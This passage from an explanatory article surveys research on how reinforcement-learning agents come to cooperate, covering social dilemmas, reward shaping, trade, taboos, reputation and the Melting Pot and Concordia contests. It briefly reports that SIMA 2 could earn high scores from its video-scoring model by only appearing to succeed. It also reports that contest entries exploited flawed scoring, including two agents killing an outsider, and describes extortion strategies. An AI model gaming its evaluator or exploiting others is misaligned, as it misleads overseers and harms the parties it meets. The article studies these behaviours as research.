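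AdA made up to six attempts at each training task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world returned to its starting state after every attempt, but AdA kept its memory, so it could earn more by using early attempts to find out which objects combined and later ones to use what it had found. The researchers stopped updating the network after training, so any improvement on a new task had to come from what AdA remembered of its earlier attempts. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA also received its latest reward as part of its observations.

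With more attempts, AdA improved on over 80% of 1,000 unseen test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its median score rose at least as steeply as that of human players, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object to move another, which was extremely rare in AdA's training. Variety again helped, as agents that drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on the test than equally large agents that drew on 200 million.

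A separate version of AdA also trained on games in which two players had the same goal. On new tasks, pairs of these agents learned within a few attempts to divide the work, for example by passing objects over a wall so that neither had to walk around it. According to the team, only the shared reward had encouraged this. As with the teams in hide-and-seek, the designers had given the players identical interests. AdA added the ability for two agents to quickly work out how to serve those interests.

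### When a model sets the tasks and judges them

XLand's reward was easy to calculate because the simulator tracked every object's position. A commercial video game has no such formula for checking events such as a player putting out a campfire. DeepMind's SIMA Team faced this problem with SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D games from screen images using a virtual keyboard and mouse. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent is a version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, trained further on recordings of people playing. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks suggested mostly by people.

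SIMA 2 needed both Gemini's general knowledge and training on gameplay. Without gameplay training, its base Gemini model completed 3.2% of the tasks in the training games, whereas SIMA 2 came close to human performance. The general knowledge helped most in unfamiliar games. In *Minecraft*, which was not among its training games, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, which did not use Gemini, did so in two.

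The team then let SIMA 2 practise in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that was new to it, without any further human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed a task that seemed achievable in the current situation. SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The scoring instructions covered whether the agent had completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team had adjusted these instructions until the model's scores agreed with people's judgements of which of two recordings was better. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts.

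The agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and after several rounds it succeeded at all of them. Its average score passed that of experienced human players. However, the model that gave these scores had also supplied the reward in training, so the scores would have risen even if the agent had only learned what that model rates highly. In a better test, people directed the agent through the game, and the improved agent got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. SIMA 2 also practiced in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates scenes a user can move through. In these worlds, practice in towns improved its scores on most tasks in natural landscapes.

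On the question of values, SIMA 2 is very different from XLand. People chose which conditions XLand's goals could contain, but the reward then depended only on the positions of objects and players. In SIMA 2, human judgement enters through the text Gemini learned from, the recorded play, the choice of tasks and the reward. If such an agent turned out to be considerate, we could not conclude that it had learned this from interacting with the world, because a model shaped by human preferences had scored its behaviour throughout.

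The reward also reflects a narrow judgement. The scoring model assesses whether SIMA 2 put out the campfire efficiently, not whether anyone was using it. Designers could make such a reward reflect more of what people care about by adding to the scoring instructions. The agent would then be learning from a model's judgement of its conduct, which is more like learning from a teacher than from the world alone. Because the model scores a video, an agent could earn a high score by only appearing to succeed.

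*Agent-World* (2026) extends the same approach to language-model agents that use software tools. It generates environments and checkable tasks, and aims new tasks at whatever the agents do badly. Its agents beat strong baselines across 23 benchmarks, and performance rose with the diversity of the environments. In October 2026, DeepMind released Genie 4, which, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. According to Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, DeepMind sees such worlds as a possible place to train agents like SIMA. Two minutes is still short for a long training run.

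*GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a set of tests based on Game Boy games, starts from the open question of whether these newer agents can gain abilities from their own practice alone or are relying on prior knowledge of the games.

### Following a goal and having one

Another experiment by Stooke and colleagues on the 2021 agent bears directly on values. In training, an agent's goal had always stayed the same throughout a game. The researchers changed the goal partway through 500 simple tasks. After the change, the agent scored almost exactly as well as one that had started afresh with the new goal and no memory of the old one.

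The agent's goal was an input, like the image in front of it, and training had produced a policy for turning any such input into action. The agent showed no sign of valuing being near the purple pyramid for its own sake, which would have given it some reason to stay there or go back. Experimenting, improvising ramps and recognising success are parts of the policy, and they are useful because they serve almost any goal.

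Training on many tasks makes this outcome likely. In a single game, an agent that became attached to the thing it was rewarded for would score no worse. Across millions of tasks, an agent with a lasting attachment to purple pyramids would score badly whenever its goal was to avoid them, and training would weaken the attachment. The variety that makes an agent more capable therefore also makes it less likely to form a preference for any particular outcome in the game. Variety does not necessarily prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal, however. Another agent learned to follow an expert and kept following when the expert misled it.

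Training on varied tasks would not remove a preference that helped in nearly all of them. The best candidate for such a preference in these experiments is the agent's growing avoidance of conflict, which was not part of any goal and persisted in a game where it brought no clear benefit. But the agent gave up nothing by avoiding conflict in that game, because both spheres were equally close. Moving the uncontested sphere further away, and pairing the agent with a co-player too weak to resist, would show whether the agent would give up any reward to leave the other player alone.

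## When do self-interested learners come to cooperate?

The teammates in hide-and-seek and the pairs of AdA agents shared a reward. Cooperation is harder to explain when each agent earns only its own reward and could earn more by taking advantage of another. In a social dilemma, such as managing a fishery or a shared irrigation system, each party gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Simple learning agents usually fail to cooperate in social dilemmas, but researchers have found several ways to get them to do so.

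### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | Player earns 2 | Player earns −2 |
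| Player defects | Player earns 4 | Player earns 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the partner 4. Defecting therefore earns a player 2 points more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. If the two meet only once and both follow this reasoning, each ends up with nothing, when each could have had 2 points if both had cooperated.

Playing repeatedly can change a player's best choice. Baker's version has a 10% chance of ending after each round, so the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. A player that always cooperates earns 2 points every round, for a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A player that always defects earns 4 points in the first round and nothing afterwards, for a return of 4. A player that alternates, starting with defection, earns 4 and −2 in turn, for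 a return of (4 − 0.9 × 2)/(1 − 0.9²), or about 11.6. Steady cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat at any discount factor above 0.5.

A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to cooperate if its partner already plays tit-for-tat. But Baker notes that when two such agents learn together from scratch, they often end up defecting against each other permanently.

### Why plain learners defect

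But a beginner does not play tit-for-tat. Let d be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the player cooperates than after the player defects. A player who cooperates gives up 2 points now. In the next round, having cooperated raises the chance of receiving 4 points by d, which is worth 0.9 × 4 × d = 3.6d. Cooperating therefore earns more points overall only if d is greater than 5/9, or about 56 percentage points.

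For tit-for-tat, d is 1. For a beginner that acts at random, d is about 0, so an agent that cooperates with it loses 2 points and gets no extra cooperation in return. Training then makes both agents defect more often. Once both nearly always defect, neither has much chance to learn whether its partner would reciprocate cooperation, and the partner would not. An agent that started to cooperate alone would lose 2 points a round, although both would be better off if they started together.

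### Does exploration help?

If learners get stuck because they stop trying cooperation, an obvious remedy is to make them try different actions more often. Two papers that first appeared in January 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether this works.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied two learners in a world that becomes barren if either defects. While the world is prosperous, a player that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 5. Once it is barren, neither player earns anything until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 40 points to each player. A player that defects once and then returns to cooperating gets only about 16, because it earns 5 points and then has to wait 20 steps on average.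 Mutual defection is also stable, because a player whose partner always defects cannot keep the world prosperous and only loses a point by trying.

Geng and colleagues added a training bonus for keeping choices varied, which gradually weakens any preference that current rewards do not support. Only about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation with a small bonus, but all of them did with a moderate one. Agents that had mostly defected now sometimes cooperated, and when both did so at once, the world stayed prosperous and cooperating became more valuable. A large bonus undermined cooperation because it also weakened the preference for cooperating.

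In Weng and Lee's *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 900 agents on a grid each played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours, and all of them used and trained a single network. The more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards. Weng and Lee tested every population at the same low level of randomness, so random moves during testing alone don't explain the difference. The network had learned to assign almost the same value to cooperating and defecting.

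Each agent in the grid saw only its own and its neighbours' latest moves, so it could not tell whether a neighbour was exploring or following what it had learned. When Weng and Lee also gave the network information about the current level of exploration and the progress of training, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Dividing the agents into ten groups with separate networks also made cooperation less sensitive to heavy exploration, but the groups cooperated much less to begin with.

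Both findings can be true, because exploration gives agents more chances to discover the benefits of cooperation but also makes them respond less reliably to one another. In the repeated game above, a tit-for-tat player that acts at random in a fraction ε of rounds has a d of only 1 − ε, so cooperating with it is no longer the better choice once it acts at random in more than four ninths of rounds. In the world that Geng and colleagues studied, the penalty for defecting comes from the environment and does not depend on how the partner responds. Their analysis also assumes that each agent's estimates of value keep up with changes in behaviour. On Weng and Lee's grid, the only reason to cooperate is the neighbours' later response, and one network must learn this from the noisy experience of 900 agents. The two experiments differ in so many ways that it is unclear which difference matters most.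 Training a shared network in a world that punishes defection would help settle this.

### Cooperation as a skill

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates by making a single choice. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, pointed out that cooperating in real life takes a whole series of actions, which an agent must learn to carry out. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a game of many steps in which the returns from cooperative and defecting policies have the same structure as the payoffs of a social dilemma. Let R be a player's return when both cooperate and P its return when both defect. Let T be the return from defecting against a cooperator and S the return from cooperating with a defector. The conditions are:

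R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

If T > R, a player may defect out of greed. If P > S, it may defect out of fear that the other player will. Both inequalities hold in the prisoner's dilemma above, where R = 2, P = 0, T = 4 and S = −2.

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two such games. In Gathering, the players collect apples worth 1 point each. Either player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but the attacker has all the apples to itself while the rival is gone. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often in worlds where apples were scarce or where removed players stayed out longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, the agents did not learn to attack.

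In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and when one catches it, every wolf nearby receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Agents hunted together more often when the extra reward was larger or when the second wolf could be further away and still receive it. Some cooperated by meeting before they chased the prey, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner before catching it.

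DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* reports that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, however scarce the apples were, but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting with a partner takes more skill than hunting alone. In both games, the larger networks were better at learning the harder behaviour. A table of payoffs would not have predicted the difference, because both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

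Agents that gave more weight to future rewards (a higher discount factor) defected more in both Gathering and Wolfpack. Against tit-for-tat, by contrast, valuing the future is what makes cooperation worthwhile. In Gathering, the extra defection is probably because an attack takes time now and brings extra apples only later. Intelligence and patience help an agent do whatever is rewarded in its particular world, and do not by themselves make it considerate.

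### Using up a common resource

A group of learners can also destroy the resource they all depend on. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues put 12 agents in an orchard where apples grow back faster if other apples are nearby. If the agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there for the rest of the game. An agent that had a small orchard to itself learned to harvest it sustainably.

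As a group, the agents were clumsy for the first 900 games or so, and the apples remained plentiful. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the beginning, when they moved at random. The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 games and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

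The agents had learned to fight, although the size of the harvest alone might suggest that they had learned restraint. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps. The agents first learned to use it when apples were very scarce, and later used it even when there were plenty. With some agents always out of action, the others could not pick the apples as fast as they grew back. In a version without the beam, the agents often exhausted the orchard before the end of the game.

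Some agents also took over territory. When Perolat and colleagues let only one of the 12 agents use the beam, that agent drove the others out of part of the orchard and harvested that part sustainably, while the others stripped the rest. When all the agents had the beam and walls divided the orchard into regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples, and on one of these maps the others never caught up.

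By late in training, each agent did better with the beam than without it, whatever the others did. The agents had reached a stable arrangement that preserved the apples, but it depended on force, and the group would have collected the most if seven of the 12 had not used the beam.

### Guilt and envy in the reward

The most direct way to make agents cooperate is to give them a social preference, a part of their reward that depends on what others receive. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had developed to explain why people often refuse unequal outcomes. In a group of N players, an agent i that earns rᵢ receives

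uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other players j. The first adds up how far others are ahead of the agent, so α measures something like envy. The second adds up how far the agent is ahead of them, so β measures something like guilt.

Guilt can make cooperation the best reply to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even when the players meet only once. Suppose guilt subtracts β from a player's reward for each point it earns above the other player. If both cooperate, each earns 2 and nothing is subtracted. A player that defects against a cooperator earns 4 while the other loses 2, so its 6-point lead reduces its reward to 4 − 6β. Cooperating is at least as good if 2 ≥ 4 − 6β, or β ≥ 1/3.

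Guilt does not change the best reply to defection. A player that cooperates with a defector still loses 2 points, while one that also defects is not ahead of its partner and so feels no guilt. Mutual defection therefore remains stable, and the outcome depends on where the learners start. Without envy, cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates with a probability p greater than 1/(3β). Two learners that each start by cooperating half the time would need a β above 2/3 to move towards cooperation.

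In longer games, players earn their points at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compared players' running totals, in which older rewards gradually fade. An agent that gets ahead then loses a little reward at every step until its lead has faded, which may be why a β of only 0.05 worked well.

They tested groups of five agents in two games. Harvest resembles the orchard described above. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when a river fills with waste, so an agent has to leave the apples to clean it. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to make another lose 50. Groups without social preferences did badly in both games.

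Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned. Cleaning made more apples grow for the others, which quickly reduced the agents' guilt. Envy did not help, because fining an idle player does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt, and one envious agent could protect the orchard by fining those that took too much. However, the fines used up much of the group's gains.

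An agent that strips an orchard gains immediately and suffers much later, which makes it hard for training to connect the loss with the action that caused it. The guilt and envy penalties apply at once, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed them, their benefits disappeared.

Agents trained in this way will sometimes give up points for others. In a simpler test, one of two agents had all the apples and could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often than agents without social preferences, although they could only lose apples by doing so. This goes further than the generosity in the bat game, which increased the giver's own future meals. But training still rewarded the guilty agents for giving, because guilt was part of their reward. The designers supplied the concern for others, as evolution may have supplied social drives in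 people, and the agents learned how to act on it.

This concern is also limited. An agent with this reward gains nothing from helping someone who is already ahead, because the reward penalizes inequality. In another test, envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples even though they gained nothing by it. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, and that guilt leads to cooperation only if nearly everyone in the group has it.

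### Hidden and changing loyalties

Baker, who had led the hide-and-seek experiment, wanted agents that would cooperate without letting others exploit them. Baker's training method keeps changing whose rewards an agent shares and partly hides this information. It never directly rewards reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who defect.

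At the start of each training game, the method divides the agents into groups at random. An agent's training reward is a randomly weighted average of its own points and those of the other members of its group. Suppose the reward gives a weight of w to the agent's own points and 1 − w to its partner's. If the agent cooperates, it loses 2 points and its partner gains 4, so its reward in that round changes by −2w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 6w. This is positive if w is less than 2/3. The agent therefore gains by cooperating, even with a defector, if its partner's points carry more than a third of the weight, and does better by defecting if they carry less.

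The agents see these weights only with random errors. Each agent knows roughly how reliable its own information is, but one agent may know much more than another. An agent that does not know whether its partner is a friend or a rival can learn from the partner's behaviour. A partner that cooperates probably shares the agent's rewards, and because group membership is mutual, the agent probably shares the partner's rewards too. It therefore makes sense for the agent to cooperate in return. Once enough agents respond in this way, even an agent that shares nobody's rewards benefits from cooperating with them.

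Baker tested the trained agents in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where each agent was rewarded only for its own points and had accurate information about the rewards. Agents trained without the method defected against each other, as usual. Agents trained with it cooperated with copies of themselves, and they learned to do so faster when their information during training was less reliable. Baker then paired these agents with a player that always defected and, separately, with one that always cooperated. They defected more often against the player that always defected, so they had not simply learned to cooperate with everyone.

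The differences in what agents knew were essential. When both agents received the same information with the same errors, they ended up defecting. When they received different information of equal reliability, they cooperated, but often kept cooperating with a player that always defected. Occasional training games against older versions of the agents also made reciprocity much more stable.

In games with three agents, where two played each round while the third watched, the trained agents also responded to what they had seen others do. When an agent first played against one it had only watched, it usually cooperated if that player had cooperated with others and defected if that player had defected. Remembering good partners over a longer period was harder, and agents managed it only after training with unreliable information and frequent games against past versions of the agents.

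Baker also tested whether agents would form teams without being told who belonged together. In the five-player game Prisoner's Buddy, each player chooses another or sits out. Two players that choose each other earn 2 points each. A player whose choice is not returned loses 2 points, and the player it chose gains 1. Ordinary learners formed no teams and earned nothing. With Baker's method, agents paired off and usually stayed together for most of the game, even though another player could tempt one of them away.

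Oasis, a more complicated game, has three agents but only enough food for two. Agents lose health as time passes, regain it by eating, and can attack each other. When the agents had trained with very unreliable information, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, which suggests that the other two were cooperating to keep it from the food. Agents that Baker assigned to fixed teams of two and one did better, so the training had not produced the best form of teamwork.

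NeurIPS's *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), a summary of the conference's reviews of Baker's paper, reports that two of the four reviewers considered the work ground-breaking, while the other two did not think it was ready for publication. One wanted a clearer account of how it related to decades of earlier research on cooperation. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance but found no theoretical justification for the method and was unsure how robust it was. They could see no difference in average reward or deaths in Oasis, whereas the published paper reports that both improved. The evidence is much stronger for the prisoner's dilemma, where Baker repeated the experiment ten times and tested several parts of the method separately.

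Baker's agents defected less against an unconditional cooperator, even though an agent rewarded only for its own points could earn up to twice as much from such a player by always defecting. This might mean that the agents care about their partners. But it may also be caution, since an agent cannot recognise an unconditional cooperator without first defecting against it, or a habit from training games in which cooperative partners usually did share the agent's rewards. One could test this by also training agents to read an accurate description of their partner's policy, then telling them that the partner would cooperate whatever they did. An agent that had held back only out of caution would start to defect.

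### Varied co-players

Researchers have also obtained cooperation without sharing rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) kept the reward selfish and changed only the partners. They used a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above halved and 100 rounds per game. Each learning agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a simple player that did not learn and whose probability of cooperating depended only on the previous round. Weis and colleagues chose these probabilities at random, so some of the simple players rewarded cooperation and others ignored it.

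Nobody told the agents which partner they had, so they had to work out its behaviour from the moves in the current game and adapt from memory alone, as AdA did. Weis and colleagues call this in-context learning, a term researchers also use for a language model's ability to learn a task from its prompt.

Other players can take advantage of an adaptable player. Suppose, with the original payoffs and discount factor, that a player cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Its d is 0.6, just above the 5/9 needed to make cooperation worthwhile, so an adaptable partner does best by always cooperating. The partner then earns an average of 0.6 × 4 − 2 = 0.4 points per round, while the first player earns 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. Making a partner cooperate on such unfair terms is extortion, and it works only if the partner adapts.

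Weis and colleagues showed that learning agents discover extortion on their own. They first trained an agent against only the simple players, and it learned to find a good response to each one during the game. They then froze its network and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, cooperating often enough to keep it cooperating while taking a larger share of the points.

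When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, both became more cooperative. This can happen because, as in the example above, each player faces a partner that is more generous after cooperation, and so has a reason to cooperate more. The agents adapted to each other's pressure within a game, and later training strengthened the change. Learners that trained from the start with both kinds of partner also ended up cooperating with each other.

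Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Weis and colleagues removed the simple players, so the agents no longer needed to adapt to different partners. In the other, they kept the simple players but told the agents at the start which partner they faced. In both experiments, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can develop a separate policy for that case, which brings back the original problem.

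The results were less stable with a more standard learning method. When Weis and colleagues used it to train two extorting agents against each other, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later returned to mutual defection. Agents trained with this method did learn to cooperate in the full mixture of partners. All of these experiments used small networks and a game with two choices. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process might lead larger models to cooperate, since these also train on varied behaviour and adapt to their context, but they did not test any.

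This route shows most clearly whether the agents learned to care. They began to cooperate with each other because each could penalize the other for defecting. The same agents mostly defected against simple players that did not reciprocate cooperation. An agent that valued its partner's points as much as its own would have cooperated with those players, because cooperating gave the partner twice as many points as the agent gave up.

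## Do groups of agents form norms that hold with strangers and with people?

In most of the experiments described so far, agents cooperated because their partners could soon reward cooperation or punish defection. Larger human groups also depend on norms, which are shared rules about how members ought to behave, and on conventions, which are shared practices such as driving on one side of the road. Groups of artificial agents can develop prices, taboos and reputations, though their designers usually supply part of each. These habits do not always work with agents outside the group, and they work with people mainly when training has prepared the agents for partners unlike themselves.

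### Learning to trade

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a world called Fruit Market, where agents pick, eat and exchange apples and bananas. Half the agents are Apple Farmers. They pick apples easily, but have only a 5% chance per step of picking bananas when standing at a banana tree. They earn 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For Banana Farmers, these skills and rewards are reversed. Each agent learned separately, from its own reward alone.

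To trade, an agent displays an offer such as "three apples for two bananas". If two nearby agents make compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit automatically. The worst price an Apple Farmer can get is one banana for three apples, and even then it gives up 3 points and gains 8. The same is true for a Banana Farmer who trades three bananas for one apple. Both sides therefore gain at every available price, and the rewards do not determine which price they should agree on.

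When apple and banana trees were equally common, the agents tried several prices and settled on three apples for three bananas. A separate population, trained where apple trees were twice as common, settled on three apples for two bananas. In further experiments, apples became more expensive when they were scarce and cheaper when bananas were scarce, as supply and demand predicts. Agents also picked slightly more apples when the price of apples was higher. On some maps where the two fruits grew in different regions, prices varied from place to place, and a few agents learned to buy fruit where it was cheap and carry it to where it was expensive.

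Other predictions failed. Making apples up to five times as rewarding for Banana Farmers should have raised the price, but it changed neither the price nor the harvest. Johanson and colleagues call these results a partial success. Production responded to price most clearly when they increased the penalty for walking and added a trading post with a fixed price. Without the trading post, the larger penalty almost ended trade.

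Trade also depended on a hunger penalty. An agent that had not eaten for 30 steps lost 1 point per step until it ate. Trained agents almost never incurred this penalty, yet when the researchers removed it, the agents hardly traded. Apple Farmers then spent much of their time slowly picking bananas, and they ate their fruit so quickly that they rarely had any to offer. The penalty had given them a reason to carry spare apples, and an agent with spare apples could discover by accident that offering them brought bananas. Without the penalty, trade still developed when the researchers made it impossible for agents to pick their preferred fruit, but more slowly.

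The automatic swap was just as important. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which reviews the experiment, explains that when agents could only drop fruit and pick it up, they learned not to give any away. An agent that puts down its apples first can't be sure of getting bananas in return. The agents in Fruit Market worked out prices for themselves, but the program guaranteed the honest exchange that human traders have to secure through trust, custom or law.

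### Learning to enforce a taboo

Norms can protect people from dangers that they do not understand. Eating maize harms health in the long run unless it is soaked in an alkaline solution, and many cultures that depend on maize soak it without knowing why. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), created a similar problem for groups of eight agents that gathered coloured berries.

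Each berry was worth 4 points, but pink berries were poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had poisoned it. Any agent could also fire a beam at another, in which case the attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

The researchers compared three versions of this world. The first had no rules. In the second, eating a pink berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour to the other agents, and whoever hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third added a "silly rule", the researchers' term for the same taboo on a harmless berry.

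The agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with the useful taboo, and the group earned more even after the punishments were deducted. Groups that also had the silly rule earned the most for a while in the middle of training. After correction for multiple comparisons, this advantage was statistically significant in two of the ten periods of training.

The order in which agents learn explains this. A taboo berry brings 4 points and a punishment takes away 35, so eating the berry loses points on average once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. Early in training, however, agents are bad at spotting an offender, chasing it and hitting it, so punishment is too rare and comes too late for them to learn which berry to avoid.

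A second taboo produces more offenders, so agents get more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it has eaten, so practice on the silly rule also improves enforcement of the useful one. Once punishment is quick and reliable, agents learn to leave both berries alone, though they must learn this separately for each colour.

Köster and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. Across 15 populations with only the useful taboo, the more a population punished early in training, the less time its agents spent poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With both taboos, the relationship was weaker (−0.39) and could have been due to chance. They also switched learning off and put single agents in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents from groups with both taboos avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the marked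 agent faster than agents from groups with only one.

The agents learned to enforce and obey rules, but they did not make any. An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), states that the environment supplied the rules and that the researchers did not model how rules arise. The program decided what was forbidden, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the agents punished for the reward rather than out of indignation. In the world without rules, where an agent always lost 20 points for hitting another, the agents quickly stopped hitting each other.

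People seem to add moral judgments to what began as practical advice. In the experiments of *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants learned that some action, such as eating poisonous berries, was inadvisable, and passed this on to others. The explanation was lost as they passed it on, leaving bare commands such as "Don't eat the purple berries!", which learners tended to interpret as rules. By the fourth generation, participants concluded that the action was forbidden and deserved punishment.

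Artificial agents can also learn what a rule requires without any punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred norms from what others did. They quickly learned the norms of experienced agents, maintained them as members of the group came and went, and converged on shared norms even when the group started with none. But these agents complied with whatever norms they inferred, and the paper does not explain what would motivate an agent to comply.

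### Learning whom to trust

Reputation lets a group withhold help from a defector that most members have never met. Baker's agents, trained with uncertain social preferences, already responded to how they had seen others behave. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) added gossip and let the agents work out for themselves what counts as a good reputation.

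In a method called COOPER, each agent gives every other agent a score between −1 and 1. Before a game, an agent combines its scores with those of its neighbours in a social network and uses the result to decide whether to cooperate. Afterwards, it revises its partner's score based on their last two encounters. The agents learn how to score and how to act at the same time, from the rewards they earn in the games. They are not told that cooperation deserves a high score or that they should treat highly rated partners well.

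Song and colleagues describe this learning as driven entirely by rewards from the environment, but training also pushes each agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores. This built-in tendency to agree may account for part of the agents' consensus.

The main test was a donation game, in which one player can give up a small reward to give another a larger one. COOPER agents that trained together learned to cooperate, and cooperated most in networks where a few agents had many connections. Standard learning agents ended up defecting. Cooperation fell sharply without gossip, and never developed when agents couldn't use their own experience. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, COOPER improved cooperation only moderately.

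The norms that emerged were quite different from human ones. In groups where everyone was connected, agents tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with, and to cooperate with partners they had defected against. Researchers who study reputation have identified eight simple rules that sustain cooperation, known as the "leading eight". Agents following these rules generally do the reverse and reward a partner that has just cooperated. COOPER's pattern can work when everyone in the group follows it, but a person who had just cooperated with such an agent would probably feel cheated by its next move.

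A single COOPER agent could also adapt to players with fixed strategies. In one test, the other nine players defected against anyone whose score was not above 0.5. Each act of cooperation raised a player's score by 0.25. Leaving gossip aside, a newcomer with a score of 0 therefore had to cooperate three times with the same partner before it could expect cooperation in return. COOPER learned to do this. When it had many connections, its good reputation spread, and the other players began to cooperate with one another too.

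In a mixed group, COOPER cooperated slightly less with players that always cooperated. Song and colleagues explain that it exploited these players only a little because always defecting against them would have damaged its reputation with everyone else.

### Meeting strangers

Agents that train together may do well only because they have learned one another's habits. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind researchers, checks for this. Researchers train a group of agents in a game, then place some of them, with no further training, in the same game with agents they have never met.

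In some tests, the trained agents are a minority and need to fit in with the customs they find. In others, they are the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few outsiders join, without letting the outsiders take advantage. The testers train the unfamiliar players to behave in particular ways. In the river-cleaning game, for example, one of them cleans only while others are cleaning, so it won't help a visitor that waits for someone else to start.

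*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition with four such games. The final evaluation tested 23 teams on 51 situations that nobody had seen in advance. Eight teams scored higher than the best of the organisers' baselines, which were mostly standard learning agents. The organisers concluded that there was plenty of room for improvement in most of the tests.

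The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. Its programmers had written a separate set for each game, including ways to tell members of their own group from outsiders. The entry had the highest average score even though it was among the weakest in the prisoner's dilemma game.

The scoring was also flawed, because teams earned points for how well their own agents did, and an entry could win without being any use to the players it met. Trivedi and colleagues found that the unfamiliar players often did badly alongside high-scoring entries. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team killed the only outsider and then shared its territory, which was not the kind of cooperation the organisers had hoped to encourage. The organisers noted that hand-written entries exploited this flaw more than learned ones did, and suggested that future contests also measure the effect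 on the other players.

### Language-model agents among strangers

The organisers' next competition replaced these agents with language models, which had already been trained on a great deal of text about human norms. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Concordia is a program that simulates social situations in text, with one language model as a game master that decides what happens after each player's move.

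The 25 teams all used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed by writing the code around it, such as its memory and the questions it was given before acting. Their agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, negotiated an alliance between villages, played social dilemmas on a reality show and decided whether to join a strike. A strike raises wages for everyone if enough workers join, but each striker loses pay. As in Melting Pot, the final tests used unfamiliar situations and co-players.

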